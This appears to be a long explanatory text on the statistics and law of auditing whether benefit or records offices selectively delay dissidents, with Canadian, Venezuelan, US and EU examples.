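A test needs very few cases if the delay is long and the auditor knows who belongs to the group. In the example programme, a 30-day delay for 1,000 dissidents was undetectable in the overall mean. An auditor with a list of the dissidents can instead subtract the mean for everyone else from the dissidents' mean in the same month. Whatever slows the whole programme slows both groups, so most of the baseline drift cancels. The remaining variation is mostly chance, and she can calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

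A significance test calculates the largest difference that chance would plausibly produce if the allocator treated both groups alike, and flags anything larger. The false alarm rate is how often the test flags a group that nobody has delayed, and auditors usually set it at 5 percent. Statistical power is the probability that the test flags a real delay of a given size. The minimum detectable delay is the smallest extra delay that the test flags with 80 percent power. An auditor who wants fewer false alarms must either accept a larger minimum detectable delay or get more cases.

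### The minimum detectable delay

Suppose the times to receipt have a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor compares *n* dissidents with *m* other people. The standard error of the difference between the two means is σ√(1/*n* + 1/*m*). When *m* is close to a million, 1/*m* is negligible, so the standard error is almost exactly σ/√*n*, which doesn't depend on the size of the programme.

The test flags differences of more than 1.96 standard errors, which chance produces, in one direction or the other, 5 percent of the time when there is no delay. A true delay of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be flagged only half the time, because the measured difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80 percent power, the true delay must be 0.84 standard errors longer than that. The minimum detectable delay is therefore 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × σ/√*n*.

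| People in the labelled group | Minimum detectable delay, σ = 2 days | Minimum detectable delay, σ = 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 days | 1.8 days |
| 100 | 0.56 days | 5.6 days |
| 20 | 1.25 days | 12.5 days |
| 11 | 1.69 days | 16.9 days |

The middle column describes the example programme. A test on 1,000 labelled dissidents would usually detect a delay of just over four hours, and a test on 20 would usually detect one of a day and a quarter. The last column describes a programme in which ordinary payment times vary much more, as they do in India. Even there, a 30-day delay is well above the minimum detectable delay for 11 people. Once somebody has labelled the group, a test can detect long delays even if the group is tiny. Large groups are needed mostly to detect short delays, and halving the minimum detectable delay takes four times as many people.

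### Payments that are still open

An auditor can compare average waiting times only if every payment has been made, and an allocator may have left the dissidents' payments pending. The log-rank test can include pending payments. For each payment made, the auditor records what share of the people waiting just before it belonged to the group. Under equal treatment, that share is the probability that the payment would go to a member. She adds up these probabilities to get the number of payments the group should have received so far, then compares it with the number the group did receive.

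Suppose that Dan and Eve, two of the five claimants in the Kaplan-Meier example, are dissidents. When Ana was paid on day 4, two of the five people waiting were dissidents, so if everyone waiting had an equal chance of being paid next, the probability that the payment would go to a dissident was 0.4. When Ben was paid on day 5, it was two out of four, or 0.5. By day 8, when Dan was paid, only he and Eve were left in the count, so it was 1. These probabilities add up to 1.9 expected payments to dissidents, but only Dan got one. The variance of each step is the probability times one minus the probability, which adds up to 0.24 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.49, for a standard deviation of 0.7. The shortfall of 0.9 payments is 1.3 standard deviations, well short of 1.96, so there isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

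The statistician David Schoenfeld derived a formula for the number of completed cases, *d*, that the log-rank test needs:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)(ln *h*)²)

Here *p* is the group's share of all cases, and *h* is the rate at which the allocator serves the group divided by the rate for everyone else. If *h* is one half, a dissident who is still waiting is half as likely to be paid on any given day as someone outside the group who is still waiting. For a group that makes up 0.1 percent of cases, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.000999, and the square of the natural logarithm of one half is 0.480. The numerator is about 7.85, so the test needs about 16,400 completed cases, including about 16 from the group.

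The example programme makes that many payments in half a day. The 16 dissidents are the limiting number, because a group half as common would need twice as many cases overall but still about 16 of its own. Serving the dissidents at half the usual rate would raise their median wait from 5 days to about 6.3. Comparing means would take roughly 17 dissidents to detect a delay of that size, so the auditor loses almost no sensitivity by choosing the test that can handle open cases.

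### When the bell curve fails

Both formulas rely on the bell curve, which can be badly wrong for a group of 16 or 20. Suppose one payment in 200 takes 180 days because of a closed bank account, and the rest behave as in the example programme. The standard deviation rises to 12.5 days, and the test flags a group of 20 if its mean is about 5.5 days above everybody else's. But a single 180-day payment raises the mean of a group of 20 by almost 9 days, and a random group of that size contains at least one such payment 9.5 percent of the time. The test should raise a false alarm about slow payment only 2.5 percent of the time (half of its 5 percent), so these false alarms are nearly four times too frequent.

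A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor draws 20 people at random from all recipients, calculates their mean wait, and repeats this several thousand times. She then counts how many of the random groups waited at least as long on average as the dissidents. About one random group in ten would also contain a 180-day payment, so she would see that a gap of this size is not unusual. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used 5,000 such shuffles to test medical risk models for unequal error rates. They shuffled patients only within sets that had the same medical outcome, so that they compared only similar cases. An auditor of benefit payments can likewise shuffle simple and complicated claims separately.

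If a test counts late payments, we can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a given result. If 14 percent of all payments are late, at least three of four given dissidents will be paid late by chance about 1 percent of the time, and at least two about 10 percent of the time. Three late payments out of four are therefore enough to raise an alarm, but two are not. In the Indian wage data for 2016–17, however, 79 percent of payments missed the 15-day limit. At that rate, all four would be paid late by chance 39 percent of the time, and a test would need 16 people, all paid late. The more common late payments are overall, the harder it is to prove selective delay by counting them.

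Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated this limit for yes-or-no decisions made by algorithms. If an algorithm refuses 30 percent of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals before their test flags it. If it refuses half of everyone, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90 percent, a group smaller than 35 can't be flagged even if the algorithm refuses every member. These results depend somewhat on the method. Their test for small groups starts from a mild assumption about the likely refusal rate and updates it with the data. At the 30 percent rate, an ordinary exact test would require seven refusals out of ten rather than six.

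*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on that test and shows how quickly its power grows with group size. In an experiment with invented data, a model approved 85 percent of qualified people in a large reference group but was set up to approve only 70 percent in some small groups. The test detected this gap of 15 percentage points in about 9 percent of runs when the small group had 5 qualified members, 52 percent when it had 30, and 95 percent when it had 120. The result for 5 members is even weaker than it looks, because about 7 percent of groups with no gap were also flagged in a companion experiment.

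These sizes count only qualified members, which for a benefit programme means people entitled to the money. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a test would need about 50 of them for 80 percent power. That is far more than one would expect from the table above, partly because a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a number of days. A 3-day delay in the example programme would also create a gap of about 15 percentage points, by raising the share of late payments from 0.6 to 16 percent. An auditor would need 4 dissidents to detect that delay using actual waiting times, but about 18 using only whether each payment was late. It is therefore worth asking the office for dates, even if it would rather provide the share of payments made on time.

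### When only some of the group is delayed

The calculations so far assume that the allocator delays everybody on the auditor's list. The list will usually be broader than the target group. For example, the auditor may have a list of an opposition party's members, while the allocator delays only those who organised a strike. The average delay across the list is then smaller than the delay the targets face, an effect called dilution.

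If the allocator delays a share *q* of the labelled people by *D* days each, the average gap between the labelled group and everybody else is *q* × *D*. The number of people needed to find a gap is proportional to one over its square, so the test needs about 1/*q*² times as many people as it would if the allocator delayed the whole group. That is four times as many for a delay to half the group, and 400 times as many for a delay to a twentieth. The true increase is slightly larger, because payment times also vary more when only some people are delayed. The table gives the numbers for a 3-day delay in the example programme, including this extra variation.

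| Share of the labelled group that is delayed | Average gap | Labelled people needed | Of whom delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 days | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.5 days | 22 | 11 |
| 20% | 0.6 days | 119 | 24 |
| 5% | 0.15 days | about 1,500 | 77 |
| 1% | 0.03 days | about 36,000 | 357 |

An auditor who knew whom the allocator had picked would need only 4 people, but with a list on which one name in twenty is right, she needs about 1,500. A more accurate list therefore usually helps more than a longer one. If she doubles the list by adding people the allocator has no interest in, she halves the gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many names, and she has only doubled them. This dilution is also the main statistical weakness of a proxy such as a district.

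Dilution matters less when the delay is long. If the allocator delays 5 percent of the labelled people by 30 days instead of 3, a comparison of means needs about 160 labelled people, 8 of them delayed. Counting extreme waits might work even better. In the example programme, two payments to labelled people that took more than 15 days would already be very suspicious, though they would not be in a programme where some waits are normally much longer than the rest.

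### Many groups and many months

A false alarm rate of 5 percent is tolerable for one test but becomes a problem when an office tests routinely. If an auditor divides recipients into 500 subgroups by district, age and type of claim, and tests each one every month, she should expect 25 false alarms a month even if the allocator treats everyone alike. An official who really is delaying people can then point to the false alarms and claim that his case is another. False alarms were also common with far fewer groups in the experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*. Each run included ten groups with no gap, and the test flagged at least one of them in 6 of the 10 runs.

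The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 500 tests, each may raise a false alarm only 0.01 percent of the time, and the limit rises from 1.96 to 3.89 standard errors. The minimum detectable delay becomes 4.73 × σ/√*n*, about 70 percent longer than before. For 20 people in the example programme, it rises from 1.25 to 2.1 days. This increase is acceptable if the delays in question last for weeks.

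Another correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, allows some false alarms but limits the share of flags that are false. For each group, the auditor calculates the p-value, which is how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one she found. She ranks the groups from the smallest p-value upward and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/500, the second with 0.05 × 2/500 and so on. She then finds the last p-value that is below its limit, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00008 and 0.00025 and none of the later ones is below its limit, she flags all three groups, whereas with Bonferroni she would have flagged only the first two.

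An auditor with reason to suspect that one union's members are waiting longer, who names them before she opens the data, is doing only one test and can keep the ordinary limit. If she has no such suspicion, she could use one month's data to find candidates and test only those on the next month's data. Of 25 false alarms in the first month, about one would recur in the second.

Testing each month's data separately also wastes information. With 20 people and a delay of half a day, a single month's test has a power of only 20 percent. If the delay lasts a year and she pools all 240 payments, the power rises to 97 percent, provided the payments are independent. Often they aren't, because a slow bank delays the same person's payments every month. She then learns little more from twelve payments to one person than from one, so a permutation test should shuffle people and keep each person's payments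 together.

Roy and colleagues tried a running total called CUSUM, which adds up how far each period's gap exceeds the normal level and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. It suits small, persistent delays, but it has to be tuned. Their simulations used the same rule for setting the threshold throughout, but all 27 false alarms came from some populations and seven of the eight missed changes came from others. An auditor who copies a threshold from another programme might therefore get too many alarms or too few.

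### Complicated cases take longer

A statistically significant result can still mislead, because the group may differ from everyone else in some way that legitimately affects how long a case takes. Suppose simple claims take 5 days and complicated ones take 20, whoever makes them. If 40 percent of dissidents' claims are complicated but only 10 percent of other people's are, dissidents wait 11 days on average and everyone else waits 6.5. With enough cases, any test would flag this 4.5-day gap, even though the allocator treated everyone alike. Dissidents might have more complicated claims because, for example, they have lost jobs, moved often or spent time abroad.

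Analysts can compare simple claims with simple claims and complicated claims with complicated ones. When claims differ in more than two or three ways like this, most analysts use regression, which estimates how many days each feature adds when the others stay the same. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a related method for rankings, which would suit an allocator that puts people in a queue. The method removes whatever the legitimate features explain from both the ranking and the protected trait, then tests whether the remainders are related. It doesn't require the formula that produced the ranking.

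It is harder to decide which features of a case an analyst can legitimately adjust for. If the allocator decides that a case is complicated, it may be doing so because of the applicant's politics. Under CARRP, the US security-vetting programme for future citizens, an officer's finding of a "concern" sends a case to the slow track, so comparing only cases with a concern would hide most of the delay. The analyst should adjust for features that were settled before the allocator knew who the applicant was, such as the number of pages in the claim, and report the gap both with and without any category that officials assign.

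### Journalists and political parties in Canada

A Canadian study of requests for government records is a good example of such a test, because the government itself had labelled the group. Canada's Access to Information Act generally requires an answer within 30 days, though offices may extend the deadline for certain reasons. The requester's identity is supposed to make no difference, but most federal departments used tracking software that let officials record whether a request came from the media or a political party, and tag it as sensitive.

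Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration, analysed 2,120 requests for records that Human Resources Development Canada (HRDC) completed between 1999 and 2001. He reported in Policy Options that requests from the media and political parties took longer on average than other requests in every year, and almost a month longer in 2000 and 2001. Roberts looked beyond the averages because journalists might have asked for more records, or for records that take longer to clear.

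Besides the requester, his regression adjusted for the year, the size of the request and the type of information. He included the year because requests surged after a scandal over job grants broke in January 2000. Large requests took 21 days longer than ordinary ones, and requests for which there were no records took 25 days less. Commercial information added about 8 days, internal deliberations about 14, and Cabinet records about two months. After these adjustments, a media request still took 22 days longer and a party request 24, according to his testimony on openparliament.ca. A newspaper would have waited about three weeks longer than a professor who also made a large request for Cabinet records in the same year.

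Tagging a request as sensitive added another 14 days, though this figure is less reliable because HRDC stopped using the tag in early 2000. Media and party requests were also more likely to miss the legal deadline. Among requests about internal deliberations, Roberts estimated the extra risk at about 14 percent in 2000 and 20 percent in 2001.

He then repeated the analysis on 25,806 requests that eight federal institutions completed between 2000 and 2002, and found similar delays in six of them. At Citizenship and Immigration, media requests took 48 days longer and party requests 34. At Foreign Affairs, the figures were 20 and 45. The other two institutions did not show the pattern, which makes it less likely that journalists' requests are inherently slow to answer.

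Roberts, in *Two Challenges in Administration of the Access to Information Act*, also gives evidence of how the delay came about, drawing on testimony from the public works department. Ministerial aides and communications staff there met every week to pick out "interesting" requests, which routinely included those from journalists and opposition parties. For the most delicate ones, the communications branch prepared lines for the press, and the minister's office had to sign off before release. The official in charge of access requests said that the sign-off often took about 20 days. This was a different department from HRDC, but the wait is close to the 22 days in the regression.

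The study has several weaknesses. Its three types of information are a crude measure of what somebody asked for, because two requests about internal deliberations can differ widely in how many people need to be consulted. Journalists also tend to ask about whatever is controversial that week. The Canadian Newspaper Association, which had an interest in the result, paid for the research. That is a reason to check the work, but the association didn't produce the data, and other people can request similar data under the same Act.

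The study also excluded abandoned requests, which probably made the delay look smaller than it was. Requesters abandoned 5 percent of their requests to HRDC in 1999, but 32 percent in the second quarter of 2000, at the height of the scandal. If journalists were more likely to drop a request once the story was no longer news, some of the longest waits are missing from the comparison. A log-rank test could have included these requests up to the day they were abandoned, though a competing-risks method would have been safer.

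The most serious challenge came from an investigation by the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada. The newspaper association had complained that departments had secret rules for media requests, so the Commissioner examined 21 institutions for the period from April 2003 to March 2005. *2008-2009 Do secret rules lead to delays?* reports that the Commissioner could not conclude that such rules existed or that there was systematic discrimination against the media across the government. The investigation did find that institutions which labelled requests as sensitive tended to delay them for unacceptably long periods, and that this also affected members of parliament, academics, lawyers and organisations.

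I think the two findings are largely compatible. The Commissioner was looking for discrimination across the whole government, and even Roberts had found the pattern in only six of eight institutions. More importantly, if officials presume that a journalist's request is sensitive and then delay sensitive requests, the label is how the requester's identity causes the delay. Comparing journalists only with other people whose requests had the same label would remove much of the difference. But the investigation weakens the claim that officials were punishing journalists for being journalists. They may have cared mainly about embarrassing topics, whoever asked.

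Complaints alone would have understated the problem. According to Policy Options, only 6 percent of the requests filed with Health Canada in 1998 led to a complaint to the Commissioner about delay or withheld records. The Commissioner's office looked more closely and found that requesters would have been justified in complaining about delay alone in almost 40 percent of cases.

### What a clean result shows

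If a test finds nothing, the average delay for the people on the list, in the cases the data cover, is probably smaller than the minimum detectable delay. For example, if a test on 1,000 correctly labelled dissidents in the example programme finds no gap, the allocator is almost certainly not making them all wait an extra week. Finding no gap is much less informative for a list of 100 people if the allocator delayed only five of them, by 3 days each, because the test would miss that delay about nine times out of ten.

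Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in every case. In their simulated data, error rates differed by 11 percentage points between age groups, but the test flagged this in none of 16 diseases. The smallest gap it could reliably have found was 33 points, so the lack of a flag was no evidence that the model treated age groups alike. (The general table of sample sizes in the same paper is best avoided. It gives 1,000 people per group a 15 percent chance of revealing a 5-point gap, but also a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points, and these can't both be right.)

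An office can hide a delay by testing the group in small parts. Suppose it delays 500 dissidents by half a day each. A single test on all 500 would almost certainly find this. If the office instead tests 25 districts separately, with 20 dissidents in each, every test has only a 20 percent chance of finding the delay, or about 2 percent after correcting for 25 tests. The office could then truthfully report no significant difference in most or all districts. Anyone who reads such a report should ask how many people each test included and how large a difference it could have found.

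Some groups are too small for any test of this kind. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating them as unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and what the staff have documented. The 11 homes in Florida were too few. Crews made no contact at 74.6 percent of all sites, so 11 given homes would all go without contact by chance about 4 percent of the time. That is above the 2.5 percent that a two-sided test allows in each direction, so even an auditor with a list of those 11 addresses could not have used such a test to show that the crew skipped them on purpose. The auditor would have needed either 13 homes without contact or other evidence, such as the crew's notes.

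## May an auditor record who the dissidents are?

An auditor with 20 correct names would usually detect a two-week delay, even in a programme with very uneven payment times. But somebody has to record and keep those names, and an official could use the list to delay the people on it. The DHS Privacy Office concluded that the FEMA crew's notes about Trump signs broke the US Privacy Act, but the notes were also the main evidence against the crew.

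In Venezuela, the same conflict involved several million people. Officials allegedly used a list of the president's opponents to punish them. Economists later measured the punishment with the same list.

### Venezuela's petition signers

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes three petitions that opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised for a vote on removing him. Almost 1.6 million people signed the first, in November 2002, but the Supreme Court blocked it. The second collected 2.8 million signatures on one day in February 2003, but the Electoral Council rejected it because people had signed before the midpoint of Chávez's term. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third between 28 November and 1 December 2003, at stations that the council supervised. It led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with over 59 percent.

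Signers could not expect to stay anonymous. Chávez warned on national television that their names would be "registered for history", along with their identity card numbers and fingerprints. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, had put the names from the first petition on his website two months after people signed it, and later added those from the other two petitions. He said he wanted citizens to be able to check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

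In spring 2004, somebody turned the list from the third petition into a computer program known as Maisanta, which spread widely through the public sector after the recall vote. The program covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official who typed in an identity card number saw the person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes. Its makers must therefore have merged the electoral roll with benefit records. A benefit office could easily have used the program to find opponents' claims and delay them, and an auditor looking for such delays would have wanted the same data plus the payment dates.

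Some people lost their jobs even before the recall vote. Three women who worked on Venezuela's border policy had short contracts that their employer had kept renewing since 1996. In March 2004, after they had signed the recall petition, the employer ended the contracts, citing a termination clause and a restructuring that never took place. They complained without success to the ombudsman, the attorney general and several courts. According to a case summary by the human-rights network ESCR-Net (2018), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later ruled in their favour and called the clause a "veil of legality" for retaliation. As of 2021, Venezuela had not complied with the court's orders.

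Three dismissals can't show how signers fared in general. Venezuela's household survey recorded jobs and wages but not who had signed, so Hsieh and colleagues linked it to Maisanta by birth date, gender and *parroquia*, a district with an average of 25,000 inhabitants. Maisanta did not list gender, so they inferred it from first names. A district of that size has roughly 12,500 women, whose birth dates are spread over some 25,000 days, so a woman is often the only one there with her birth date. About 7 million voters had a unique combination of the three traits. Another 3 million shared theirs only with people who had made the same choice about signing, so it didn't matter which of them was in the survey. The final sample contained 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and early 2006. Matches failed more often in large districts, so the economists gave more weight to the people they matched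 there.

The matching also shows why removing names from a list gives people little protection. The economists could determine how most adults in the survey had signed without using names or identity numbers from it, and a hostile official could do the same.

The economists compared signers with people who had not signed any of the three petitions. Signers had earned about 9.5 percent more and had more schooling even before the petitions, so the economists measured how the gap between the groups changed from its 1997–2002 level.

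| Change relative to non-signers, compared with 1997–2002 | 2003–04 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, signers of any petition | +0.3 points | −1.5 points |
| Earnings, signers of any petition | −0.3% | −5.0% |
| Earnings, signers of the first or second petition only | +3.0% | +1.5% |
| Earnings, signers of the third petition | −3.0% | −9.3% |

In the version that Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) published under the same title, earnings still fall by 5 percent and employment falls by 1.3 percentage points. The earnings estimate is fairly solid, at almost three standard errors from zero in the working paper. The employment estimate is only just over two standard errors from zero, so its size is less certain.

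A comparison made only in 2005–06 would have misleadingly suggested that signers were favoured, because they still earned about 4.5 percent more than non-signers. Delivery times could mislead in the same way if dissidents tend to have simple claims and were once paid faster than everyone else. An auditor should therefore ask for records from before the suspected targeting began.

The third petition provides the best evidence that the list itself caused the losses. All the signers had opposed Chávez, but Maisanta identified only those who had signed the third petition. People who signed only the earlier ones had no measurable loss, even though their names had also been online. However, people who signed again after explicit threats may have been more committed, or more outspoken at work, and this could also explain their losses. The relative earnings of third-petition signers had already fallen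 by 3 percent in 2003–04, when Maisanta had barely begun to circulate. That fall may reflect dismissals like those of the three women, or something else may already have been reducing their pay.

A slump in signers' lines of work is a less likely explanation, because non-signers in the same occupations and sectors, and non-signers with more schooling, had no clear fall in earnings in 2005–06. Signers lost about a tenth of their public-sector jobs, and more of them moved into informal work. In a separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008, 10 percent of those who had changed jobs since 2002, only about 17 people, said that politics had played a part. Others refused to answer.

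The study measured jobs and wages, but did not test whether signers waited longer for benefits. It also measured a gap between two groups, so if a ministry gave a signer's job to a non-signer, the gap includes both the signer's loss and the non-signer's gain. People who vote in one district and live in another may have been matched with strangers, which would usually make the measured gap too small. The working paper came out in 2009, five years after the dismissals began, so it did little to prevent the harm it documented.

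### The American ban on political records

The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies from building a list like Maisanta. Under 5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(7), an agency must "maintain no record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which protects speech, religion, assembly and petition. The ban does not apply if a statute expressly authorises the record, if the person concerned authorises it, or if the record is pertinent to and within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity.

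The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes how courts have read the rule. Under government guidance, agencies should interpret the protected activities as broadly as is reasonable. A record can violate the rule even if it is outside any official filing system, so an auditor's private spreadsheet would count. But the record has to describe protected activity. One appeals court thought photographs of prisoners with their visitors obviously did, while another held that the label "tax protester" did not.

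The ban covers only federal agencies, so it does not stop a state government, a newspaper, a university or a trade union from keeping a list. Congress and its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, are not agencies under the Act either. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents, which includes nearly everyone who applies for citizenship and might be put into CARRP. It does not protect organisations, so the ban probably did not apply to the IRS's private count of conservative and liberal applicants in 2012, because those applicants were groups.

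An auditor could most easily record who belongs to a union or a party by asking members for permission to do so and to look up their payment dates. One court has held that people may withdraw such permission later, so the auditor would need a way to remove them from the list. The members who volunteer may also not be representative. Suppose 1,000 union members belong to a programme in which 14 percent of payments take more than 30 days, and the allocator treats them like everyone else. About 140 of them will be paid late by chance. If only those 140 volunteer, everyone on the auditor's list will have been paid late even though nobody targeted them. To avoid this, the auditor should recruit members before their payments fall due and then follow all of them, including those who are paid on time.

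Congress could create an exception for audits, but it would have to do so expressly. A general power to audit a programme would probably not be enough. In 1977 a federal court considered a law that denies federal jobs to people who advocate overthrowing the government. The court accepted that the law could justify files on membership in groups with that aim, but not wholesale files on political beliefs.

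The law enforcement exception is harder to predict because the courts disagree about its scope. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit included administrative investigations, while the Eleventh Circuit required a connection to past, present or anticipated violations of laws that the agency enforces. An inspector general who has received a credible complaint of political delay would have a reasonable argument for recording the complainants' politics under the Sixth Circuit's reading, and perhaps under the Eleventh's. Screening all recipients every month without a complaint would be much harder to justify. The exception is therefore less useful for screening, which is meant to find grounds for suspicion, than for investigating once those grounds exist.

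The same exception has given security agencies considerable freedom. The FBI once opened a national security investigation into a schoolboy who had written to 169 countries for information for his own encyclopedia. An appeals court dismissed his claim under this rule. Another appeals court held in 1996 that an agency may keep such records after an investigation ends if they were pertinent when it collected them, so a list made for an investigation can outlast it by many years.

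A ban on political records also gives wrongdoers a reason to destroy them. In *Gerlich*, rejected applicants for jobs at the Justice Department alleged that an official had searched the internet for their political affiliations, printed out evidence of liberal ones and attached it to their applications with handwritten comments. The annotated applications and printouts had been destroyed by the time the courts considered the case. In 2013 an appeals court held that senior officials should have preserved them, and that a court could infer from their destruction that the records would have supported the applicants. Without that inference, an agency might have benefited from destroying such records.

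### Political opinions under EU law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include political opinions, trade-union membership, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and health. "Processing" covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing them. The GDPR usually allows processing if the person explicitly consents, and also allows it for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it.

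*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act, which since 27 July 2026 has provided such a basis for finding and correcting bias in AI systems. An earlier provision gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In explaining their reasons, the legislators give an example close to selective delay, in which a biased tool for assessing permit applications effectively keeps certain groups from public services.

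Who may rely on this permission depends on the AI Act's definitions, which are reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and may be a public body. A benefit office that uses an AI system to decide whose claim to handle first is therefore a deployer. The office may process data on claimants' political opinions if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It must also meet six conditions.

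| Condition | Consequence for an audit of delay |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The office must first consider tests that need no political labels |
| Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, but birth date and district may still identify people |
| Strict, documented access for authorised staff | A log can reveal who opened the list |
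| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The office cannot give the labels to an independent auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A court or researcher may be unable to repeat the test later |
| Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary | A regulator can check the justification |

An outside auditor is normally neither a provider nor a deployer, so it cannot rely on Article 4a itself. The fourth condition also stops the office from sharing its labels with outside auditors, though it is less clear whether an auditor hired to work on the office's behalf counts as one of the "other parties". A cautious office would keep the data in its own building, run the auditor's test there and hand over only the group averages. But the office under suspicion would then choose the labels and run the test. An ombudsman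 or a university would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people it follows.

The article has other gaps. It applies to AI systems, so it does not cover a clerk who leaves certain files unopened, and probably does not cover a simple sorting rule that officials wrote themselves. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, which might exclude an automated version of CARRP. Article 4a's wider permission to look for bias explicitly creates no duty to do so, so an office that would rather not know can decline to look. The article also does not help an office find out claimants' political opinions, which dissidents have little reason to disclose to an office they suspect of punishing them.

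In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities objected to an earlier draft. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported a wider permission in principle, because undetected bias can do more damage than the processing needed to find it. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that harms people.

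The authorities' main objection was that the draft made it too easy to use sensitive data. The European Commission had proposed to replace the existing standard, "strictly necessary", with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the others. The authorities wanted strict necessity everywhere. They also wanted the permission for lower-risk systems to cover only bias serious enough to justify the intrusion, and asked for concrete examples. They worried too that the word "may" left it unclear whether these companies and offices would have a duty to look for bias.

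The legislators accepted much of this. The final text restores the strict necessity requirement, names the harms that justify processing, gives permits as an example and rules out a new duty. It does not set a separate threshold for how serious a bias must be, so an office could still rely on the article for a fairly minor bias. EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities should supervise this processing. Their supervision would be a real safeguard where they are independent of the government.

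### Is the list more dangerous than the delay?

People who want auditors to have the data can point out that its absence has often protected allocators. The caste gap in Indian wage payments was measurable because job cards record caste, whereas TIGTA's second audit largely lacked case lists and could not produce a full count. An office that records nothing about politics can truthfully answer every complaint by saying it has no evidence of political discrimination. The European Union gives a similar reason for Article 4a, saying that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

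Venezuela is the strongest example for those who consider the list the greater risk. Tascón also gave a protective reason for publishing the names, but it did nothing to limit how others used them. The lists were removed from his website and the Electoral Council's after the recall vote, but by then officials had Maisanta. Article 4a's safeguards are much better than anything Venezuela had, but the office itself has to control access, keep the log and delete the data. If its director ordered the delay, these safeguards depend on the suspect. A later, dishonest government may also inherit a list that an honest one compiled.

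An allocator that singles out dissidents must already have some way of recognising them, so it may learn little from an auditor's list. But it may know only 50 organisers by name, while the list adds 5,000 ordinary members it had never noticed. If the allocator is not singling anyone out, the audit has created a list of opponents in an office that had none. The economists who studied Venezuela avoided most of this problem because the government had already published and distributed the names.

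No audit of long delays needs a list nearly as large as Maisanta. A couple of hundred names can be enough to find a month's delay, even when most of them are wrong, but finding a delay of a few days can take well over a thousand. The shortest delays therefore need the largest lists but do the least harm, which makes the risk of collecting so many names hardest to justify.

A short list of volunteers, kept for one investigation and then deleted, seems defensible in a country where courts and regulators can punish its misuse, but an official list is much harder to defend where they can't. The three Venezuelan women complained to the ombudsman, the attorney general and the courts, and none of these institutions helped. An auditor inside that state would probably have had no more success, and the list would have stayed with the government. In such a country, the names are safer with a union or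 a foreign university that the government cannot search. That body would still need the payment dates, which the office holds, and a way to compare them with its list without revealing the names to the office.

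## Can delays be compared without an official list of dissidents?

Auditors can compare delays without an official list of dissidents, but they lose precision or have to rely on someone else's honesty. They can use a recorded trait such as district as a proxy for political views, match delivery records with a list that a union keeps, read tables that a statistics office publishes, or ask recipients how long they waited.

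### Districts that voted for the opposition

An auditor without a list of dissidents can use a proxy, a recorded trait that stands in for an unrecorded one. District is the most convenient proxy for politics, because most delivery records include an address and election results are public. The auditor adds each district's election result to the records and checks whether similar cases take longer in districts where the opposition did well.

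*The Political Logic of Government Disclosure* (Berliner, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2019) compares delays without such a list, using requests for government records in Mexico. Federal agencies had 20 working days to answer, or 40 with an extension. Almost everybody filed through one website, whose public data omit the requester's name but include the municipality. The officials who first received a request could also see the name and address.

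The researchers used a computer model to sort the requests into 20 topics by their wording, then compared only requests to the same agency, on the same topic and in the same year, such as two questions about spending sent to the environment ministry in 2008. They also adjusted for the municipality's population and poverty, the length and complexity of the request, the agency's recent workload, and how closely the wording resembled newspaper stories about corruption. They left out Mexico City, the source of about half of all requests, because so many journalists and campaigners file from there that an address is a poor guide to the requester's politics. This and some smaller exclusions left 456,747 requests.

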